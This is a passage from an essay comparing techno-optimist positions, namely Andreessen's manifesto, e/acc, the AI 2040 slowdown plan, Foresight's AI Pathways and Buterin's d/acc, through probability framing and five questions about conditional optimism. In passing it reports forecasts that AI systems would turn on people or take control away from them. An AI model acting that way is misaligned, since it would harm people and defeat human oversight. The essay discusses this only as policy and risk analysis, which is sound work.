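Hope requires less than optimism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) sets out a "standard account" in which a person hopes for something if they want it and believe it is possible, however unlikely. An optimist also thinks it more likely than not, or at least more likely than other people think based on the evidence. A patient can hope for a miraculous cure without being optimistic about getting one. By this standard, Danaher's weakest techno-optimism is closer to hope than to optimism.

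Many philosophers think the standard account of hope leaves something out. *Imaginative Hope* (2024) discusses two prisoners serving life sentences who both want to escape and agree that they have a small chance. One is full of hope and focuses on the possibility of escape, while the other despairs and focuses on its improbability. Perhaps producers of hopeful visions can change which of these people focus on, even when they can't change the odds.

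Hope doesn't necessarily make people act, though. The climate campaigners Extinction Rebellion use the slogan "hope dies, action begins", because they think hope encourages people to wait for politicians or inventors. *Imaginative Hope* accepts that hope can be complacent. Someone who expects a sudden technical breakthrough to stop climate change has little reason to do anything about it. To be motivated, people also need beliefs about what success would require and what their own part would be.

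Hope can be conditional or unconditional, and a person can be a conditional optimist without being an optimist overall. The philosopher William James called the position between optimism and pessimism "meliorism", which treats salvation as possible but not inevitable. A meliorist can think that things will probably go badly and still think it worth trying to prevent that.

### The distinction in numbers

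Probabilities make these differences easier to see. Let G be a good outcome and A some action that people might take. P(G|A) is the probability of the good outcome if they take the action, and P(G|not A) is the probability if they don't. The gap between the two, P(G|A) − P(G|not A), measures how conditional someone's optimism is. Here are three invented speakers:

| Speaker | The action, A | P(G\|A) | P(G\|not A) | Gap |
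|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent optimist | Any action at all | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Safety advocate | Developers adopt safeguards | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Accelerationist | Governments leave builders free | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The complacent optimist has the attitude Romer compares to waiting for presents, and believes that nothing anyone does makes a difference. A fatalist who puts the chance of a good future at 0.1 whatever happens also has a gap of zero. A conditional optimist must therefore have a high P(G|A) as well as a gap.

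The other two speakers have the same gap, so conditionality alone does not separate a safety advocate from an accelerationist. The two differ when asked about the same action. If A is government regulation that requires safeguards, and the safety advocate thinks it would work, the advocate's numbers are still 0.8 with regulation and 0.3 without it. The accelerationist's are now 0.4 and 0.9, a gap of minus 0.5. Both think policy matters a great deal, but they disagree about which policy is dangerous.

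Karpf gives the example of the self-driving car company Cruise. California ordered it to halt operations after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and kept going for another 20 feet, and the company lied to regulators about it. Andreessen and Smith could both still call themselves optimists about self-driving cars, but Karpf guessed that Andreessen would think the regulators were doing more harm than the company, while Smith would want penalties large enough to deter other companies.

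The gap also doesn't measure how likely people are to take the action. The overall chance of a good outcome is P(G|A) × P(A) + P(G|not A) × P(not A). If the safety advocate thinks there is a 20% chance that developers will adopt the safeguards, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.4. The advocate would need to put the chance of adoption above 40% to think a good future more likely than not. Danaher's claim that optimism helps to bring about what it predicts is mostly a claim about P(A), because children who believe in the treehouse are more likely to help build it.

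Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has given most of the figures for such a sum. He runs the AI Futures Project, a small group that writes detailed scenarios. In July 2026 he and his colleagues published one in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down. The group puts the chance of this plan, or something like it, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He also thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions. If we take this to mean a 60% chance of catastrophe without the plan, the overall chance of avoiding one is between 42% and 49%. On these numbers, Kokotajlo is a conditional optimist about his plan but slightly pessimistic about the future, which fits his remark that people are not going to solve the problems in time.

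Two cautions apply to all such numbers. Rival governments that sign a treaty on AI probably already get along fairly well, and part of the good outcome may be due to that. P(G|A) should therefore describe what would happen if people took the action, which is harder to estimate than how well things go in the worlds where they happen to take it. Speakers can also mean different things by G. Beff Jezos, as a post-humanist, might be satisfied with a future that a safety advocate would call extinction, and comparing their probabilities would not reveal that difference.

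### Five questions to ask of an optimist

Few people attach numbers to their optimism, but anyone can ask them what the numbers would depend on:

1. Is the condition named? Without a definite A there is nothing to be conditional on.
2. Can it fail? If the speaker treats the condition as certain to be met, the optimism is unconditional in practice.
3. Who must act? A condition that falls on "humanity" falls on nobody in particular.
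4. What happens if they do not? The answer gives a rough value for P(G|not A).
5. Would the speaker accept delay to meet the condition? The answer shows whether the condition takes priority over speed.

The invented accelerationist does well on most of these. The condition is freedom from regulation, governments can withhold it, and a good future is much less likely without it. But only regulators have to meet the condition, and they can do so by holding back. It requires nothing of developers, whereas the safety advocate wants them to do extra work and perhaps to wait. The accelerationist would also refuse delay, because the condition is meant to prevent it.

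The accelerationist is right to reject delay if it causes more deaths than it prevents. Karpf quotes Andreessen's view that when somebody prevents an AI that could have saved lives, the resulting deaths are "a form of murder". Answers to the fifth question show which camp people belong to, but not which camp is correct.

The table below applies the questions to a slogan, a scenario and a policy essay. The slogan is Jeff Bezos's remark about climate change, "you can invent your way out of any box", from a 2019 interview that Danaher quotes. The scenario is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, and the essay is Romer's.

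| Question | Bezos | *AI 2040* | Romer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the condition named? | Vaguely: determination, passion and strong goals | A US–China deal to slow AI, which each side can verify | A rising tax on greenhouse gases |
| Can it fail? | He is "sure" that people will do it | Yes, and its creators expect it to | Yes, if the United States does not lead |
| Who must act? | "We humans" | The American and Chinese governments, then AI companies | The American government, then others |
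| What if they do not? | No answer | Superintelligence by about 2030, with a high risk of disaster | More invention that makes fossil fuels cheaper |
| Would the speaker accept delay? | No answer | Yes, about ten years or longer | Partly |

Bezos does badly, but he was giving a short answer to a journalist. He may have had a detailed climate policy in mind, which a slogan is too short to include. A conditional and an unconditional optimist could equally use the same slogan, so we can't tell from it which kind of optimist is speaking.

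*AI 2040* does best, which is not surprising because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two countries would control the supply of new AI chips, track down about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. They would then pause development once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend.

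Alexander also describes how the plan could fail. Arms control agreements can fall apart. The START nuclear treaties held for a few decades, but the 2015 deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could also secretly train a dangerous system on the missing 1.5% of chips, and chips and algorithms would keep improving until anyone could hide what they needed. He therefore thinks waiting fifty years would be a mistake, at least while people remain in charge of the weapons. So even people who want a slowdown limit its length, although Rodriguez and Cox say the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

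Within the story, however, the American part of the condition cannot fail, because the scenario's creators decided that America would make only good choices while everyone else behaved realistically. They imagined good decisions, as the commenter on FLI's worldbuilding contest recommended, but gave less attention to why an American president would make them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that politicians do not see AI as a race with China to superintelligence, and that a government that did might take over the AI companies. The 5–20% estimate is a better guide than the scenario to whether the condition will be met.

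Romer's essay states a precise condition and names who should act, but it makes the action sound easy. He writes that it will seem painless in retrospect, and he is "willing to bet" that once the United States takes the lead, other countries will be easier to coordinate than most people think. He admits that getting the United States to lead will be difficult. The question about delay also applies poorly to his essay. He would give up some progress in extracting fossil fuels, but he wants to redirect invention rather than slow it down. Delay matters more for AI because Kokotajlo and others fear that the technology will arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

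### Anyone can add "if we get this right"

A booster could object that conditional optimism is easy to imitate. An executive who promises an end to disease need only add "if we get this right" to count as a conditional optimist.

"Getting it right" usually just means reaching the good outcome, so P(G|A) is 1 by definition and P(G|not A) is 0. The gap between them is 1, the largest possible, even though the sentence has no content. The phrase fails the first question because it names no action that people could take or neglect before they know the outcome. It also fails the third, because "we" could be the company, its regulators or everybody.

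Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, proposes a similar check for caveats in essays by the heads of AI companies. He asks whether an acknowledgement of risk narrows the claims that follow, introduces real alternatives or still holds by the end of the essay. One of his examples is Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age*. Altman concedes that the story will not be entirely positive, then says that "the upside is so tremendous" that people owe it to themselves to work out how to navigate the risks. Barkett thinks the second half keeps the first from affecting the argument. He is judging only the text and has no evidence about how readers took it. The concession also does poorly on the five questions, because Altman does not say what navigating the risks would involve or what would happen if people failed.

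The grammar of a hopeful vision can suggest who has to act. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of 14 texts by the "AI executive elite", describes a utopian passage in which AI acts and "we" passively receive the benefits. Adding an "if" to such a passage changes very little unless the writer also gives people something to do.

A determined booster could go further and answer all five questions insincerely, but the answers have drawbacks that the five-word phrase does not. If an executive names the people who must act, those people can refuse. An honest answer to the fourth question means telling customers and investors how badly the product could turn out, and others can try to enforce a promise to accept delay.

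Kokotajlo has accepted sacrifices of this sort. He told Semafor that people who want the growth and abundance need to avoid the risks. This could be read as a longer version of "if we get this right", but he attaches it to a plan that would slow down every leading AI company and that he knows is unlikely to be popular. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), he thinks it is still good to recommend the right policy to an audience that is "probably not going to listen". An executive who says "if" in an essay can be judged the same way, by whether the company supports or opposes a specific delay that a government proposes.

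## What accelerationists hope for and why

Accelerationists would oppose almost any delay of that kind. Marc Andreessen argues mainly from economic history and Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account, mainly from physics, though they share several arguments about markets and power. Like Andreessen, Verdon has money at stake. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) notes that he co-founded Extropic, an AI hardware start-up.

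### Growth as a cure for misery

Andreessen thinks growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources have limits, which leaves technology. He also thinks societies "grow or die", because people who cannot make more start to fight over what they have.

He supports this by listing past problems and the inventions that solved them. The Green Revolution, which brought high-yield crops and fertiliser to poor countries, dealt with starvation. Electric light dealt with darkness, indoor heating with cold, and vaccines with pandemics. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused.

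Most critics accept that technology has removed a great deal of misery, but they dispute how much of the credit belongs to technology alone. Andreessen's manifesto lists the Green Revolution and the internet among technology's successes. Governments and charitable foundations paid for much of the Green Revolution, and the American defence department paid for the early internet. Andreessen argues in the manifesto that markets create the wealth that pays for basic research and welfare. That is a fair answer, but it means that somebody has to tax the wealth and spend it well.

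A bigger difficulty is that nothing on the list could make its own plans. Past success with lamps and vaccines is weak evidence about machines that may outthink their owners. Andreessen answers in the manifesto that people "will always be the masters of technology", but he gives no argument for "always", which anyone worried about superintelligence would question first.

Andreessen's claim about jobs has a similar weakness. He says that in a free market the economic principle of comparative advantage guarantees high employment, whatever machines can do. For example, a lawyer who types faster than any secretary still gains by hiring one, because typing takes up hours the lawyer could bill for legal work. But the principle only shows that people will have something to sell, not how much they will get for it. If a machine types for less than the secretary's rent, the secretary may find work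 only at a wage too low to live on. Andreessen answers that technology has raised wages for 300 years, but throughout that time people still had to do most of the thinking.

### Markets against planners

The second argument comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central office can know what millions of people need and what it costs to supply them, whereas prices carry that information without anyone having to collect it. Andreessen concludes that entrepreneurs will put a technology to uses that no planner would think of. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators work with crude models of a chaotic system, and that a hierarchy fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt.

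Nuclear power is Andreessen's main example. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the United States never built most of them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. He thinks this was perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

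This argument rests on the disputed premise that prices include everything that matters. Prices include costs to buyers and sellers, but not the harm to someone who dies of a virus that a stranger designed with AI. An accelerationist can reply that regulators would misjudge that danger too, as they arguably did with nuclear power. That is a good reason to distrust particular rules, but a weaker objection to a liability law, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause without requiring officials to predict anything. Liability also has a limit, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

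Verdon gave a more general defence of markets in a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. Computer scientists distinguish between exploiting the best option found so far and exploring others that might be better. Verdon thinks markets explore because many people try different things at once, while central control only exploits. He wants to preserve variance, meaning a wide spread of approaches and results. The *Notes* support this with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members' fitness varies more.

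Hsu, who largely agrees with Verdon, objected that people who fear AI would accept plenty of variance as long as the chance of a terrible outcome for humans stayed very low. Verdon replied that nobody can have both, because the unexpected inventions that change the world come from the same extremes as the disasters.

Venture capitalists, however, make roughly that trade for a living. A fund that backs 100 companies can lose only the money it put in, so one huge success can pay for 99 failures. Fisher's theorem also depends on the population surviving its failures. If an experiment with AI killed all of humanity, no other population would be left to benefit from the lesson.

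### Deaths from delay

Andreessen argues on moral grounds that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the common causes of death that AI could fix.

Whether he is right depends on how likely AI is to kill people, which the manifesto does not discuss but other accelerationists do. The Last Invention's *The Accelerationists* (2025), a podcast episode featuring Verdon and the investor Reid Hoffman, presents AI as one item in a portfolio of risks, adding a danger of its own but reducing so many others that the total risk falls. In an example Verdon gave Hsu, an asteroid wipes out a civilisation that chose stagnation, while one that kept accelerating has the technology to protect itself.

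The portfolio argument is stronger against giving up advanced AI for good than against a pause. An asteroid large enough to end civilisation is extremely unlikely to hit in the ten years or so that the AI Futures Project's plan would take. Pandemics and nuclear war are more serious risks over that period, and a pause does leave people exposed to them for longer. Whether a pause would still save lives depends on how much safer it made AI, and accelerationists mostly expect very little improvement.

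### The danger of central control

Verdon most fears a large gap in AI power. He told Hsu that if one company or country had far better AI than everyone else, it could predict and control them. The extreme case is a "singleton", one AI or authority with no rival. He wants developers to publish capable models so that power spreads, and he encourages people who care about safety to work on open-source AI. Reason asked in a headline whether there should be a "Second Amendment for AI", a reference to the American constitutional right to bear arms.

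Hsu set out the political part of the argument in steps:

1. To prevent dangerous AI, somebody has to stop everyone from building it, since a country that carried on would overtake the rest.
2. Only a world government could do that.
3. Whoever ran the world government would control the only powerful AI, and so would control everyone else.

Verdon added that such an office would attract the people who should not hold it. He thinks most people who fear AI mean well, and he called Anthropic's Dario Amodei a good person. But he expects that less honest people will take over whatever the well-meaning ones build.

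This argument probably has the widest appeal, since people who dislike both companies and governments can accept it. Its second step is the weakest. The nuclear arms treaties had inspections but no world government, and the *AI 2040* scenario has two rival powers checking each other's chips. Such a deal might well collapse, as its own advocates say, but that is a different danger from global tyranny. Publishing capable models does make it harder for one owner to dominate, but it also lets more people misuse them.

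Verdon's argument also conflicts with his slogan, "accelerate or die". Hsu predicted that if one region slowed AI down while another built it as fast as it could, the fast region would dominate. Verdon agreed that the others would fade out. If so, a race is likely to produce the gap in power that he considers most dangerous. Open-source releases could narrow that gap if the leader were willing to share the technology that put it ahead.

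### The thermodynamic argument

Only e/acc combines its economics with a theory of the universe. In a public Twitter conversation in March 2023, transcribed as *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), its founder, Beff Jezos, said that a physicist can easily become a nihilist because the universe may end in heat death, with no usable energy left, which makes everything seem pointless. He said that understanding the forces that produced life and intelligence pulled him out of this nihilism. e/acc therefore gave him hope before it became a position on AI policy.

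The argument in the *Notes* runs roughly as follows:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more of the energy and uses it up. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation.
2. Life is matter of this kind, and evolution and intelligence have made it better at capturing energy.
3. Companies, nations and markets are larger organisms that do the same.
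4. The universe therefore favours futures with bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.
5. People should help this process along, mainly by leaving markets free.

In a post that Reason quotes, Jezos described e/acc's project as building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* calls the underlying idea "somewhat memetically sticky", meaning that it spreads fairly easily.

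The *Notes* credit the first step to a result in statistical physics associated with Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks. In a simple form it states:

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat the process releases into its surroundings, T is the temperature and k is a constant. If Q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This explains why a shattered glass does not put itself back together.

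But the equation compares a process with the same process run backwards, not two different futures, such as a galaxy full of data centres and a quiet planet of farmers. Comparing those would also require knowing how easily matter can get from its present state to each of them. England's idea is an attempt to address such cases, but a general tendency in driven matter would still be far from enough to forecast stock markets.

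Thermodynamics also does not determine how fast things happen, which is what accelerationists care about. At room temperature and pressure, diamond is less stable than graphite, the soft carbon in pencils. Diamond should therefore turn into graphite, but the change is too slow for anyone to notice.

The move from step 4 to step 5 is even harder to defend. A reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a woman with cancer whose doctor declines to treat her. The doctor explains that it is the will of the universe that her body should return its nutrients to the soil. That may be true, but it is no reason to let her die. Similarly, the universe could favour civilisations that use a lot of energy without anyone having a duty to build one.

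Verdon partly answered Hsu by arguing that pleasure and suffering are rough signals of whether a living thing will survive. Effective altruists often try to increase pleasure and reduce suffering, but he thinks it is better to aim directly at survival and growth, which physicists can measure by how much free energy (energy that can be put to work) a civilisation captures. The link between pain and survival explains why pain evolved, but it does not show that pain is unimportant, since a toothache is bad even for someone certain to recover.

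Verdon's preferred measure is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by their energy use. In Carl Sagan's version, a civilisation that uses P watts scores (log₁₀P − 6)/10, so humanity, at about 20 trillion watts, scores roughly 0.73. Every tenfold increase in energy use adds 0.1, whatever the energy is used for. He told Hsu that he hopes to set out the theory more carefully in peer-reviewed papers with colleagues from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's school.

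### Must people stay in charge?

Andreessen put Jezos at the top of his list of patron saints, but the two want different futures.

| | Andreessen | Verdon |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of progress | Falling prices and rising incomes | Free energy captured |
| Future population | 50 billion people or more | Changed humans, human-machine hybrids and independent machines |
| Who is in charge | People, with machines working for them | Whoever adapts fastest |
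| If humans disappeared | A defeat, since people are "the ultimate resource" | Acceptable if intelligence continued |

The last cell is an inference from the *Notes*, in which Jezos and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". They compare the wish to keep intelligence human with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. They also expect conscious machines to outcompete unconscious ones, so they see no need to worry about a future of clever machines that feel nothing. Their only support for this is the assumption that consciousness is useful. If they are wrong, unconscious machines could fill the universe, with nobody there to enjoy it.

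By 2026 Verdon was putting it more gently. He told Hsu that people need not leave their brains behind, that biology has room for improvement, and that he wants people and machines to benefit each other. He wants AI to help people live longer and to help engineer humans who can live comfortably on Mars. When Hsu described people for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity, Verdon said he understood, but treated their attachment as an evolved bias. He still thinks people who stay as they are will gradually die out.

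This difference matters more than the physics when comparing hopeful visions. Andreessen and Verdon can be allies because both now want governments to leave them alone. But a person could accept every economic argument in the manifesto and still be appalled by the future described in the *Notes*.

### The manifesto's enemies

Andreessen says that his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. The many ideas he names include terms from business and public policy, such as "sustainability", "social responsibility", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He also names central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, censorship, credentialed experts in ivory towers, the wish for fewer people and Thomas More's *Utopia*.

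Advocates of existential hope hold several of these ideas. Their term is the counterpart of existential risk, which is also on his list, and the Future of Life Institute practises risk management on the largest scale it can. They would share Andreessen's dislike of stagnation and probably of monopolies, and they are not trying to make anyone miserable about technology. But his scheme has no place for people who love technology and also think that some of it could kill everyone.

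His attack on *Utopia* also fits awkwardly with his expectation that almost everything will become as cheap as pencils. In the manifesto, he describes his philosophy as material rather than political, and the future he expects as "not Utopia, but close enough". *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) rejected both descriptions the day after the manifesto appeared. Meyer is more convincing about politics, since a text with a list of enemies that includes statism and socialism is plainly political. Andreessen has a point about utopia, because he expects people to remain flawed and offers no blueprint for how they should live.

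### Conditional progress, unconditional benefits

Andreessen's manifesto contains a surprising amount of conditional optimism. One of its listed "patron saints" is Paul Romer, who compared complacent optimists to children waiting for presents and conditional optimists to children planning to build a treehouse. Near the end, Andreessen quotes David Deutsch saying that people have a duty to be optimistic because the future is open and they are responsible for it, a passage that would also fit in a Foresight Institute newsletter.

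Noah Smith distinguished whether technology will advance from whether it will improve human life. Andreessen's optimism about the first is conditional. He thinks stagnation is a real possibility, and that avoiding it takes both freedom to build and ambitious people who choose to. His optimism about the second is nearly unconditional. He admits that machines take some choices away from people, but says the abundance they create more than makes up for it. He never describes an invention that people should not build, or a way of building AI that would turn a good outcome into a bad one.

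Verdon's position is harder to classify. He told Hsu that progress is inevitable over a long enough time and that nobody has the power to stop it. He also said that frightened people could bring about a totalitarian world government that would stifle it. These claims are consistent if he is certain about progress in the universe but worried about progress on Earth. In that case, his certainty is not much comfort, since the progress he considers inevitable could be made by another species.

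Verdon also believes that people steer the world towards whatever they expect, so an obsession with doom makes doom more likely. Danaher makes a milder version of this claim in defence of optimism, and it is a common reason for producing hopeful visions. Verdon takes it much further when he suggests that disaster would be far less likely if people stopped thinking about it. But people can study a disaster without causing it, as engineers do when they study how bridges collapse.

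### How large is e/acc in 2026?

The e/acc movement has no formal membership, and nobody has counted its supporters. It was fashionable in late 2023. Studio Dirt described many competing labels for positions on technology, and one joke at the time challenged people to name ten offshoots of e/acc.

Some people who work on AI safety now doubt that e/acc is a movement. They can name very few prominent members. Some of the members they have met hope AI will replace humanity, while others expect it to be fairly ordinary. People who went to large e/acc meetups in London say these have stopped, although smaller ones continue under other names. Sceptics suspect that e/acc survives mainly because its opponents find it so annoying, and because journalists and film-makers need someone colourful to speak for the other side. Verdon had a prominent part in *The AI Doc*, and his conversation with Hsu was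 for another documentary, *Machine God*.

Supporters reply that e/acc was always a loose network, and that plenty of people in technology share its conclusions without using its name. Anyone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe has a good reason to want it sooner, whether or not they accept e/acc's arguments from thermodynamics. This reply is reasonable, but it suggests that e/acc itself contributed little. The American public does not share e/acc's conclusions, since most adults think AI is developing too fast.

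Verdon told Hsu that when he arrived in the San Francisco area, every AI laboratory worried mainly about safety, and that he set out to provide a counterweight. He now sees his influence among the city's start-up founders, many of whom he counts on his side, and in Elon Musk's plans for SpaceX, where he hears "e/acc gospel". He also approves of the US administration's preference for deregulation.

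Maréchal (2026), a critic of the industry, describes something similar in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*. She writes that SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and is valued at more than $2 trillion, relies heavily on the claim that AGI or superintelligence is close in its pitch to investors. She argues that the beliefs behind such pitches, including a moral duty to build the technology as quickly as possible, have moved from the fringe of the industry into the mainstream.

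Verdon and Maréchal agree on the direction, which is some evidence for it, but both have reasons to make the ideas sound influential. Neither shows that e/acc was the cause. Musk founded SpaceX twenty years before the first e/acc post and was already talking about Mars. Companies also have an ordinary commercial interest in avoiding rules, and American conservatives opposed regulation long before AI became a concern, so a campaign against AI laws can use all of Andreessen's arguments without drawing on Jezos. People can easily adopt the case for markets and the fear of central control without the e/acc label, and few besides the movement's founder have taken up the thermodynamic god.

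## How existential-hope advocates separate themselves from boosters

Many advocates of existential hope are as keen on technology as the accelerationists are, so they distinguish themselves mostly by attaching conditions to their optimism. For example, Foresight Institute's *The Existential Hope Podcast* explores how the future could be much better than today "if we steer it wisely". But this phrase has the same defects as "if we get this right".

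The programme's newsletter is a little clearer about who should act. In it, the Foresight Institute tells subscribers that what each of them studies, works on or does has a real impact on where society goes. This at least gives readers something to do, though few could affect superintelligence much by changing jobs.

Foresight Institute also describes the newsletter's subject as "evidence-based paths to ambitious futures". Evidence can support parts of such a path. A laboratory result may show that a treatment for ageing could work, but not that longer lives would make a society better. In April 2026 Existential Hope asked which technology that doesn't exist yet would be best, and looked for the answer in more than 100 conversations and essays on positive futures. These sources are good evidence of what hopeful people want, but much weaker evidence of what will work.

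Foresight's worldbuilding course probably does more to keep its students from boosterism. They learn "backcasting", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology*. They start from a future they want and work backwards to find out what would have to happen first. A student who does this properly ends up with a list of conditions, which answers the first of the five questions.

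### A prize for hopeful memes

In 2026 Existential Hope offered $10,000 for the best short, shareable piece of media about a realistic and hopeful future. Entrants had until 1 November to submit images, videos of under two minutes or threads on X. The three suggested themes were humanity overcoming a big risk, a technology that makes life radically better, and global cooperation. The programme's staff choose the finalists and the Foresight community votes for the winner.

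Judges look for clarity, originality and the potential to spread. They also ask whether an entry presents "a hopeful and possible vision", a low bar that philosophers' standard account of hope also sets. This criterion excludes impossible inventions, such as perpetual motion machines, but it doesn't exclude advertisements. A funny, well-made clip in which a company's AI cures cancer could do well on all of the criteria.

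The theme of overcoming a big risk is more demanding, because a meme about an averted disaster has to show the danger and usually shows somebody averting it. But entrants can ignore that theme, and no criterion rewards them for naming a condition, an actor or a possible failure. The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest was stricter, since entrants had to explain how their world had come about, but they also had far more space. A meme has room for about one idea, so it would be odd to expect it to include a policy.

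### The conditions in *AI Pathways*

The programme's scenarios are much more detailed. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote two of them, set in the years up to 2035, after interviewing experts and collecting several rounds of comments. The Foresight Institute published them in August 2025 as *AI Pathways*. Its *Two new AI futures mapped out* calls them starting points for criticism, "not predictions or endorsements".

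In the first scenario, Tool AI, people get many of the benefits they hoped for from AGI without building it. They use powerful systems that are often narrow and have little agency, so the systems help with tasks but do not pursue their own goals. This requires developers to scale up such tools instead of autonomous agents. The Existential Hope Podcast's *Tools or Agents?* (2025) names incentives, legal liability and design choices as ways to steer developers towards this.

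Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who also advised on the scenario, was the guest on that episode. He states the condition more bluntly in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his proposal Keep The Future Human. He argues that people should "close the Gates" to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence, at least for a while, and build many other forms of AI along with institutions to manage them.

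The second scenario takes its name from d/acc, Vitalik Buterin's proposal to favour defensive and decentralising technologies. It describes a world of local initiative, strong privacy and infrastructure that can survive shocks. This scenario depends largely on economics. Community-owned solar panels and batteries have to earn money, for example by selling services to the national grid, and the community gets backup power as a by-product. Petrini and Erkers imagine the technology becoming cheap enough for this to happen.

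Both scenarios include failures. Poverty remains a problem in the Tool AI world, even though public funds that own shares in AI infrastructure and robots pay dividends to citizens. The d/acc scenario describes "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power and poor ones still lose power when the grid fails.

In both cases the plan works but leaves some people out. It would be a more serious failure if the plan never happened. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) introduces the scenarios as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI", and Tool AI clearly depends on somebody stopping that race. Companies already sell AI agents, so stopping would now mean giving up products as well as plans. The programme did ask Aguirre to test whether such a future was plausible, and discussed incentives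 and trade-offs with him.

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* is vaguer about who should act. It invites policymakers to consider how their proposals would fare in each world, funders to spot areas where money would help, and citizens to think about their own role. This is sensible advice on how to use a scenario, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for stopping the race.

Foresight also invited strangers to estimate how likely its futures were, which boosters rarely do. It worked with Metaculus, a forecasting website, to publish questions about milestones in each scenario, and offered $5,000 to the eight people who left the best comments. The questions stay open until 2030. Forecasts like these help with the second question, whether the condition can fail, because they estimate how likely that is.

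Readers responded to the invitation to criticise. One commented under Foresight Institute's launch post that batteries are far too expensive to store several days' electricity, that growing food in containers under artificial light is very inefficient, and that most scientists would rather specialise than have several careers, as they do in the d/acc scenario. The commenter was also surprised that nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, at least in the near term. In a survey the commenter had run on the same forum, only one of 39 people voted to ban AI agents.

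A member of the project's team replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim solution that would leave people free to develop AGI later, once they had better systems for handling it. The experts might have answered differently if the question had been about giving up AGI for good. Foresight had also picked the experts, so their agreement is little evidence of what experts in general think. But the reply does settle the fifth question, about delay, because it means that people who choose Tool AI are choosing to wait for AGI.

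### Vitalik Buterin's answer to Andreessen

In November 2023, six weeks after Marc Andreessen published his manifesto, Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, responded with an essay, *My techno-optimism* (Fortune, 2023). He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he disagrees about AI, which he considers fundamentally different from other technologies. He warns that a badly built superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. He also doubts that the pursuit of profit will produce the best technologies unless people deliberately choose them.

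His alternative is d/acc. The "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic and differential. Buterin wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, and he sorts these into four groups:

- For large physical threats, power and communications that keep working when central systems fail.
- For very small ones, mainly germs, air filters, vaccines and early detection of new viruses.
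- For hackers, encryption and more secure software and hardware.
- For lies and manipulation, tools such as Community Notes, which lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts.

He would not speed up superintelligent AI or technologies that mostly help attackers, although d/acc does not ban everything it chooses not to speed up. The economist Glen Weyl, who advised on Foresight's d/acc scenario, told Big Think that someone who learns to drive carefully "can go very, very fast". Weyl thinks people should argue less about speed and more about direction.

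Buterin also has a political reason for favouring defence. People who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful authority. His example is Switzerland, a free society whose mountains made it easy to defend. Unchained quotes his complaint that both sides of the AI debate have too many plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power". He shares Guillaume Verdon's fear of central control but doesn't conclude that AI should advance as fast as possible.

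It is difficult to decide which technologies are defensive. *Beyond defensive technology* raises the question of whether an anti-missile missile is the same as a missile, and calls for a more systematic distinction than Buterin's division between big and small threats. It suggests that good defensive technologies preserve the status quo, as a sprinkler does in an accidental fire. This criterion fits sprinklers but doesn't exclude a dictator's surveillance cameras, which also preserve the status quo.

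*You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1* accepts that making defence cheaper has merit, but objects to "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that inventing defensive technology is mostly enough to give defenders the advantage. An air filter, for example, protects people in a school only if the school buys it and someone replaces it when needed. Defensive acceleration (d/acc) therefore needs governments and other large buyers as well as inventors, which makes its condition harder to meet than it first appears.

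Superintelligence is an even harder case, because it could arrive before the defences are ready. In *d/acc*, a follow-up to the first essay, Buterin (2025) considers making people legally liable for harm that their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two at a critical moment. Few accelerationists would agree to that. Buterin does have an interest in decentralised technology, which includes blockchains, but a plan for turning off most of the world's AI hardware is hard to read as promotion of AI.

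### Brendan McCord's third way

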